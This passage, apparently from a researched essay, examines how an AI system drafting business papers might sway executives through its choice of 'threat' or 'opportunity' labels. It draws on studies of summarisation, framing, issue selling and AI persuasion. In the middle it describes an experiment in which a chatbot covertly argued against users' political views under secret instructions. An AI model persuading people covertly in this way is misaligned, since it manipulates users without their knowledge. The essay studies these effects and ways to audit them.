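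Much of the problem seems to come from what the summaries leave out. Caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts made up 25 percent of the facts in the filings but 9 percent of those in the summaries. Lee and colleagues added the missing context back to summaries that had changed a judgment. This restored the original judgment in 37 percent of cases for the filings, compared with 16 to 19 percent when they added the same number of random or routine facts. Asking for the context at the start also reduced changed judgments for filings, from 31.5 to 21.2 percent.

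For the bookkeeping company, such a summary might keep the 200 cancellations but omit the 120 from the month before, or keep the rival's price but omit its lack of telephone support. The summary would still be true, but the launch would look worse. This would not be a label effect, although someone reading the summary might well choose a different label. A bullish or bearish judgment separates good news from bad, as "opportunity" and "threat" do, but it does not indicate how controllable the issue is. The readers in this study were also models, not investors or executives.

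Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, used four older and mostly small models to summarize news interviews and product reviews. Another model classified the sentiment of each source and its summary, and the two differed in 21.9 percent of cases. When the sentiment of a review changed, it most often went from positive to neutral. Interviews shifted in both directions between neutral and negative, somewhat more often toward neutral. Changes from positive to negative, or the reverse, were rare. Some of the apparent changes may be mistakes by the classifying model.

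*Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026) also describes a drift toward neutral summaries, and attributes it mainly to a part of training that discourages a model from moving too far from an earlier version of itself. *CLEAR* (2025) reports a similar tendency when Llama 3.1 rewrites arguments, but the evidence is slight, since average positivity fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 percent on the study's scale.

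If this drift extends to business notes, a model may remove some of the alarm from "this is a serious threat to us" before the committee sees it. However, a calm summary is not necessarily neutral. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) examined one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems and asked whether each imposed an interpretation on the events. Larger models such as GPT-4 often did so more than the human writers. For one article, the human summary said that a study had found donkey and water buffalo in South African burgers and sausages, while the system's summary described a "growing scandal". The smaller systems imposed fewer interpretations, though Pastorino and Moosavi think this was often because those systems wrote worse summaries.

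The two sets of findings are compatible because the studies of tone compare a model's summary with its source, while Pastorino and Moosavi compare it with a summary that a person wrote. A model could tone down an article and still interpret it more freely than a cautious journalist would. Pastorino and Moosavi recorded whether a summary contained an interpretation, but not whether the interpretation was favorable, so their results do not show whether a model would be more likely to use the threat label or the opportunity label.

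### Whether models prefer one of the two labels

There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of whether models lean toward "threat" or "opportunity" when they summarize business issues or write SWOT analyses. A useful test would record where a model puts a development that fits under either heading, such as the rival's launch, and whether it lists the launch twice. Counting the entries under each heading would not be enough, because a SWOT includes both headings and a model will usually fill both.

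A request for a single label could hide the ambivalence altogether. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses "ambiguity collapse" to mean a model's reduction of an open-ended concept to one definite reading, though according to the paper a model often has to choose a reading to be useful. The case studies cover rules for AI behavior, models that judge other work, and legal interpretation, so it is still a guess whether the same thing happens with strategic issues.

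A direct test would give a model the bookkeeping notes in three versions and count how often its paper calls the launch a threat rather than an opportunity. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Notes given to the model | Papers that say "threat" |
|---|---|
| The notes call the launch a threat | 80% |
| The notes use neither word | 60% |
| The notes call the launch an opportunity | 30% |

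The 50-point difference between the top and bottom rows would show how strongly the model follows the label it receives. The middle row would show which word it chooses without a label, but using "threat" 60 percent of the time would not necessarily be a bias, because the figures in the notes might justify it. Researchers could check by changing the number of cancellations and by asking managers to label the same notes. They would also need many papers from each version. If the model used "threat" in 12 of 20 papers from the unlabeled notes, the result could easily be chance, but 240 of 400 would be clear evidence that it used the word more than half the time.

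## How much a drafter gains by choosing the label

Managers were choosing labels for their superiors long before language models could do it for them. In 1993, Dutton and Ashford wrote about issue selling, meaning people's efforts to influence whether others in their organization notice an issue and how they understand it. Executives cannot attend to every issue, so the managers below them compete for their attention, and how a manager describes an issue may decide whether it gets any.

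Dutton and Ashford distinguished the packaging of an issue from the process of selling it. Packaging includes the words a manager uses, how they present the issue and what they include in it. The process includes whom they involve and whether they go through formal channels. Suppose the head of support at the bookkeeping company wants the committee to discuss the rival's launch. Besides calling it a threat or an opportunity, the head of support could show a chart of cancellations, read out a letter from a customer who left, or win over the head of finance before the meeting. If the committee then discusses the launch, the label may have contributed little to that decision.

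The best label may also depend on whether the drafter wants to get an issue onto the agenda or a proposal approved. Dutton and Ashford reasoned in 1993 that threats attract top managers' attention. But according to the University of Michigan's *Seven steps to selling your idea to the boss*, Ashford and James Detert later advised managers to frame an idea as a positive opportunity instead of a response to a threat. Perhaps executives are more likely to read a paper if it describes a threat, but more likely to favor its proposal if it describes an opportunity. However, the newspaper proposals that stressed the threat of the internet won funding as well as attention.

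### Whether packaging works

Dutton, Ashford and others followed up the 1993 account by asking 42 midlevel managers at a nonprofit hospital about their successful and unsuccessful attempts to sell issues. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* summarizes the results, published in 2001. The managers said they packaged an issue by making a business case for it and connecting it to other issues or goals. They also involved colleagues and superiors, prepared carefully and waited for the right moment. As the summary notes, all of them worked for one organization and were describing past events. A manager whose proposal succeeded may credit the business case even if the hospital would have approved it anyway.

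Andersson and Bateman (2000), in *Individual Environmental Initiative*, compared successful and failed attempts by 132 people to promote environmental issues at American companies. Those who succeeded framed and presented their issues in particular ways, watched environmental developments more closely and used several tactics to influence others. Whether some of these behaviors worked depended on how committed the company already was to the environment.

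This is better evidence that packaging is associated with success, but the issues differed as well as the packaging. If a government is about to ban a chemical, an employee can easily describe the issue as urgent, and the company has good reason to act whatever the employee writes. The participants had also volunteered as environmental champions, so they may have been unusually skilled or persistent.

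Executives' existing beliefs may matter more than the seller's choice of words. *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* followed employees of a high-tech manufacturer for six years as they tried to bring environmental considerations into the design of manufacturing processes. They changed their approach as they gained resources and learned from earlier attempts. The study concludes that selling works by activating recipients' existing ways of thinking. A committee that reviews competitors every month may therefore find it easier to deal with a threat, and one that spends its meetings on new products, an opportunity.

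Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019) found in *The money or the morals?* that moral language influenced management more than economic arguments when employees raised social issues such as poverty or employee rights, although such employees tend to believe that economic arguments work best. In an earlier presentation of the research, Mayer (2016) reported five studies in which the business case had no effect. The moral case sometimes helped, and worked best when it fitted the organization's mission and values. According to Michigan Ross, the evidence includes surveys and an experiment. The proposed explanation is that managers expect to feel guilty if they do nothing.

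A drafter who writes "threat" because executives supposedly respond only to threats could be making the same kind of mistake. However, a moral argument gives managers a reason to act that the business case lacks, while the word "threat" adds no such reason to the figures on the rival's launch.

### AI advice on real proposals

Some approvers already read documents that AI has drafted. *Ghost Framing Theory* (2026) gives the example of Flybridge Capital Partners, an investment firm that built software to take in a startup's pitch, research the market and draft the standard "Why invest?" memo, including an assessment of the risks. Founders can also use AI to write their pitches, so the partners at such a firm may read one model's account of text that another model wrote.

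Such a memo may be quite good. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which AI evaluations of business plans correlated with those of experienced investors. But the review also warns of an "illusion of objectivity" and cites another study in which participants accepted more than half of an AI's incorrect answers.

The experiment closest to an executive's situation tested the effect of adding a written argument to AI advice. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues worked with MIT Solve, a platform that funds projects with a social purpose. They asked 72 experts and 156 community screeners to decide which of 48 real submissions to a health challenge should advance to the next stage. They randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: working alone, seeing GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the submission, or seeing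 that recommendation with a written rationale.

Screeners with AI advice were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a submission than screeners without it. When GPT-4 recommended failing a submission on subjective criteria, which depend on personal judgment, screeners followed the advice 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference for objective criteria. Experts and other screeners responded in much the same way, so knowing the field did not seem to reduce the advice's influence.

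The 12-point difference shows that text can change what people do with the same recommendation. This is relevant to labels because deciding whether an ambiguous issue is a threat is also a subjective judgment. But the difference measures the influence of a whole rationale, which, unlike a single word, can point out weaknesses that a screener had missed.

The additional influence does not seem to have improved the decisions. A later paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and colleagues, 2025), analyzed 3,002 decisions. Both groups with AI advice made better decisions than screeners working alone, but those who also saw a rationale did no better than those who saw only the recommendation. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes newer results in which recommendations alone improved decisions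 but recommendations with rationales did not. Screeners who saw rationales too often followed mistaken advice to reject, and so turned down more submissions that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

Telling approvers that AI drafted a paper may not make them more careful. In *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*, Hedrih (2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policies moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points. The messages were equally persuasive whether the researchers attributed them to AI or to a human expert, even though most participants believed the attribution.

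A drafter also may not need a conversation to be persuasive. Argyle et al. (2025) found little evidence that tailoring a political message to the reader, or letting the reader interact with the AI, made it much more persuasive than one generic message. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of seven studies in which the results depended partly on whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

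AI's advantage over people in persuasion, where it has one, seems to come from supplying more information. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with professional canvassers, champion debaters and others in nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than even experts who had prepared and could win £1,000 bonuses. After coaching, though, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. An AI drafter may therefore influence a committee more through the number of facts and arguments it can supply than through its choice between "threat" and "opportunity".

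### Eight weeks of asides and one open conversation

Most of these experiments ensured that participants would read the persuasive text. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They had 3,160 registered voters in three American states use a custom-built chatbot for four weeks before the treatment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

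The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The effects on support for a payment of $1,500 a month were 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point effect is too small to distinguish from zero, so the measure in standard deviations, which combines three questions, gives a better comparison.

The covert effect was weak partly because the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40 percent of participants. But the effect on people who did encounter the argument was still only about 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert arguments were also brief, and they appeared in conversations about something else. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

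An executive who reads the paper on the rival's launch cannot avoid the subject in this way, because the committee asked for the paper and all of it concerns the launch. The committee may also decide within an hour of reading it, and that timing could matter. Among participants whose conversations in the day before the final survey had offered an opening to bring up basic income, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. Velez and colleagues caution against treating this comparison as causal, because what participants talked about partly determined who was in this group.

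A smaller experiment within the study more closely resembles a request for a paper. Before the main treatment, participants had to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented either a positive or a balanced view. They did not choose the subject or the slant. The positive version moved their opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A drafter who slants a whole paper might therefore have much more influence than the eight-week result suggests, though less than an open advocate in a long conversation.

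Other differences should make executives harder to influence. They usually know their market better than most voters know basic income, they can question the drafter or ask a colleague who disagrees, and their decisions have consequences for them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An approver can inspect the reasons when "this is a threat" appears next to the cancellation figures, but not if they read only the first line of the paper.

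People may also notice a slant. Compared with participants who used the ordinary chatbot, those who used the covert one rated it somewhat more biased and were less willing to keep using it, although they trusted it about as much. Unlike a voter, who can switch to another chatbot, an executive may have to keep reading papers from the system their company bought.

### An estimate for 50 proposals

None of these experiments changed only the word "threat" or "opportunity" in a business paper. To get a rough idea of how many decisions a drafter could affect, we can use the gaps of 7 and 19 percentage points in how often people chose to innovate in Zürn and colleagues' two experiments. Suppose an executive considers 50 proposals a year, each responding to a development that the drafter could reasonably call a threat or an opportunity. If the label alone produced gaps of this size, changing it on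 every paper would change the following number of decisions:

50 × 0.07 = 3.5

50 × 0.19 = 9.5

Executives will already hold firm views on some proposals, such as those they have spent months arguing for. If they hold firm views on half the proposals and the label cannot change those views, the range falls to between 1.75 and 4.75 decisions.

The gaps came from changing the events, so the word by itself might produce only part of them. The calculation can allow for this:

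changed decisions = N × g × (1 − f) × w

N is the number of proposals, g is the gap, f is the share of proposals on which the executive holds a firm view, and w is the share of the gap that the label alone would produce. Nobody has measured w, so the one-fifth in the last row is only an example.

| Assumptions | With a gap of 7 points | With a gap of 19 points |
|---|---|---|
| No firm views, and the word produces the whole gap | 3.5 | 9.5 |
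| Firm views on half the proposals | 1.75 | 4.75 |
| Firm views on half, and the word produces a fifth of the gap | 0.35 | 0.95 |

At the bottom left, the drafter changes about one decision every three years.

The figures in the first two rows probably overstate what a drafter gains by choosing the label. One reason is the difference between a word and an event. Another is that the figures compare papers labelled "threat" with papers labelled "opportunity". A drafter gains less if the alternative was a neutral paper. If a neutral paper would produce results halfway between the two, choosing either label over neutral wording would change half as many decisions.

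Lane and colleagues' experiment also makes the larger gap, 19 points, look implausible for a single word. Explicit AI advice to pass or fail a submission raised rejections by 9 points. A label, which recommends nothing, would need about twice that effect. The comparison is imperfect because advice to pass may have offset some of the additional rejections, and many screeners may already have agreed with the AI.

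The estimate could also be too low. In another experiment by Zürn and colleagues, top managers innovated much less under threat than under opportunity, so results from the general public may understate how executives respond. The calculation also gives only the net change. If the word "opportunity" leads an executive to approve six proposals they would have rejected and reject two they would have approved, it changes eight decisions, but approvals rise by only four.

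Executives could not learn the size of the effect from their own records. An executive would need about 690 decisions with each label to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in approvals from 72 to 65 percent, the rates in the first experiment. Even the larger fall in the second experiment, from 77 to 58 percent, would require about 90 decisions with each label. An executive who sees 50 proposals a year would need almost four years to collect those 180 decisions, and the company and its market would change during that time.

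The number of changed decisions also doesn't show how much harm the changes do. If a label mostly changes choices between options that really are close in value, choosing the other one does little harm. But an executive may be undecided because the evidence is poor, and then one of the options could turn out to be far better.

### Changing the terms of a decision

The estimate covers only whether the executive says yes or no. The label could also affect how much the company spends on a proposal, who controls the project and whether staff can experiment.

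An invented example shows how much a count of approvals can miss. It uses the approval rates of 72 and 65 percent and the budgets of $260,000 and $300,000 from the earlier table on label and event effects:

| | All 50 papers say "opportunity" | All 50 papers say "threat" |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals approved | 36 | 32.5 |
| Average budget | $260,000 | $300,000 |
| Total spending | $9.36 million | $9.75 million |

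With the threat label, the company approves fewer projects but spends more on each, so its total spending rises by only 4 percent. Someone who looked only at the total might conclude that the label made hardly any difference, and someone who only counted approvals would miss the larger budgets.

The bookkeeping company's committee might approve the cheaper version after reading either draft. After the threat draft, it might approve $300,000, put the chief executive in charge and order a full launch in four months. After the opportunity draft, it might approve $260,000 and let the sales staff first test two prices with 100 customers each. A study that recorded only whether the committee approved it would show no label effect, although the company might learn very different things from the two projects.

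The terms are plausibly more sensitive to the label than the answer is. The cancellations, enquiries and prices in the draft help the committee decide whether to respond, but not who should run the project. If Dutton and Jackson were right that managers fill in missing details to fit a category, the label should have the most influence on the parts of a decision that the draft leaves open.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. Control tightened at Gilbert's newspapers and in Kamphuis's threatened teams, but neither study tested the effect of the word "threat" by itself.

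A drafter can influence the terms more directly by writing them into the proposal, for example "The sales team should test two prices before the launch." Most committees will probably then decide less for themselves than if the drafter had left the terms blank. A company can also easily limit the label's influence by requiring that drafters use every paper to propose a budget, name the person in charge and say what staff will test, so that readers have fewer gaps to fill. This gives the drafter more influence over the terms, but the committee can see and question that influence.

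Some approvers may respond in much the same way whichever label the drafter chooses. Organizations tended to take broader and riskier action when their chief executives had mixed feelings about an issue. A chief executive who already sees both good and bad in the launch may want to test prices even after reading the draft that calls it a threat.

### One drafter serving many decisions

When 50 managers each write one paper, some will habitually see threats and others opportunities, but an AI system that drafts all 50 may favor the same label every time.

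Suppose that, compared with a neutral paper, the word "threat" lowers the chance of approval by 3.5 points and the word "opportunity" raises it by 3.5 points. If each human drafter is equally likely to prefer either word, their effects on the total number of approvals will mostly cancel out. The typical net change is:

0.035 × √50 ≈ 0.25 decisions

If the AI system always uses the same word, the effects add up:

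0.035 × 50 = 1.75 decisions

The AI system's net effect is seven times as large, even though the label is just as likely to change any particular decision in both cases. An executive considering one paper is therefore no worse off with the AI system. But its errors all go in the same direction, so the company could end up with too few new products, for example, instead of wrongly approving a few and wrongly rejecting a few others.

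The difference between independent drafters and a shared system grows as more companies use the system. With 1,000 companies and 50 proposals each, independent drafters would typically change the total by about eight approvals, while one system that always leans the same way would change it by 1,750. The companies might also be competitors. If several suppliers of bookkeeping software read that a rival's launch is a threat, they may cut their prices in the same month and make the threat worse for one another.

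A consistent drafter is also easier to test. Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders can detect a change by giving it the same prompts and comparing the answers. A company could run the test with the bookkeeping notes on its drafting system, but not on a manager, who could not write 400 papers on one launch without remembering the earlier ones. Once the company knows that its system calls most mixed issues threats, it can change the instructions or warn the people who read the papers.

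These tests would show how the system labels issues, but not whether its labels affect executives. A company would still need to randomly assign labels to papers and record what the approvers decide. Several companies that use the same system could combine their results to reach the hundreds of decisions required.

Human drafters have a further incentive to be careful, because a manager who repeatedly raises false alarms will lose credibility. An AI system has no career at the company, and the people who rely on it may come to distrust it, but only if someone compares its labels with what happened later.

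### What an independent reading removes

Approvers can reduce the drafter's influence by forming their own view before they read the label. A committee member at the bookkeeping company might first receive only the prices, cancellations and enquiries, write down a provisional response, and then read the paper. If the paper differed greatly from that response, the member would have reason to ask the drafter what the label is based on.

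Some evidence suggests that closer examination helps. In Lane and colleagues' experiment, screeners who clicked more while considering AI advice to fail a submission on objective criteria were more likely to override the advice, especially when it came with a rationale. But screeners who already doubted the advice may have clicked more to find support for their doubts. Wright's account of the newer results suggests that people tend to rely on a rationale instead of checking the submission themselves, so examining the evidence first may be safer than planning to examine it afterwards.

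*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) draws a stricter conclusion from the experiment and suggests that organizations withhold AI rationales when people screen ideas. It also suggests that AI make the strongest possible case for an idea before people score it, to balance their tendency to notice what could go wrong. An executive could use the first suggestion for a long list of minor proposals and the second for the few that deserve a full discussion. Hearing the case for an opportunity would not make the executive's reading of the issue independent, however, because the AI would again be supplying a persuasive text.

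Executives will not have time to read every paper this way. If an approver independently reads a share q of the papers, and doing so removes a share r of the label effect on each, the share of the total effect that remains is:

remaining effect = 1 − q × r

If the approver reads 20 of the 50 papers independently, and this removes three-quarters of the label's effect on those 20, then 70 percent of the total effect remains. The estimate of 3.5 to 9.5 changed decisions falls to about 2.5 to 6.7. The benefit would be greater if the 20 papers concerned the largest sums or the most ambiguous issues. Reading only the obvious cases this way would remove very little of the effect, because the label was unlikely to change those decisions anyway.

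An independent reading also replaces the drafter's judgment with the executive's, which may itself be biased toward seeing threats. Two executives who write down their views separately would at least find out whether they disagree.

The largest gap in this protection is that it doesn't reveal facts the drafter leaves out. Gooding traces the idea of a frame to Gregory Bateson, who compared it to a picture frame that directs viewers' attention to what is inside and away from what is outside. Reading the figures before the label gives executives a fresh look at what is inside. But if the drafter has omitted the 300 additional enquiries, a careful reader will probably see a threat whichever word is at the top. To check for omissions, the executive would occasionally have to read the sales team's emails and the full monthly figures that the drafter worked from.
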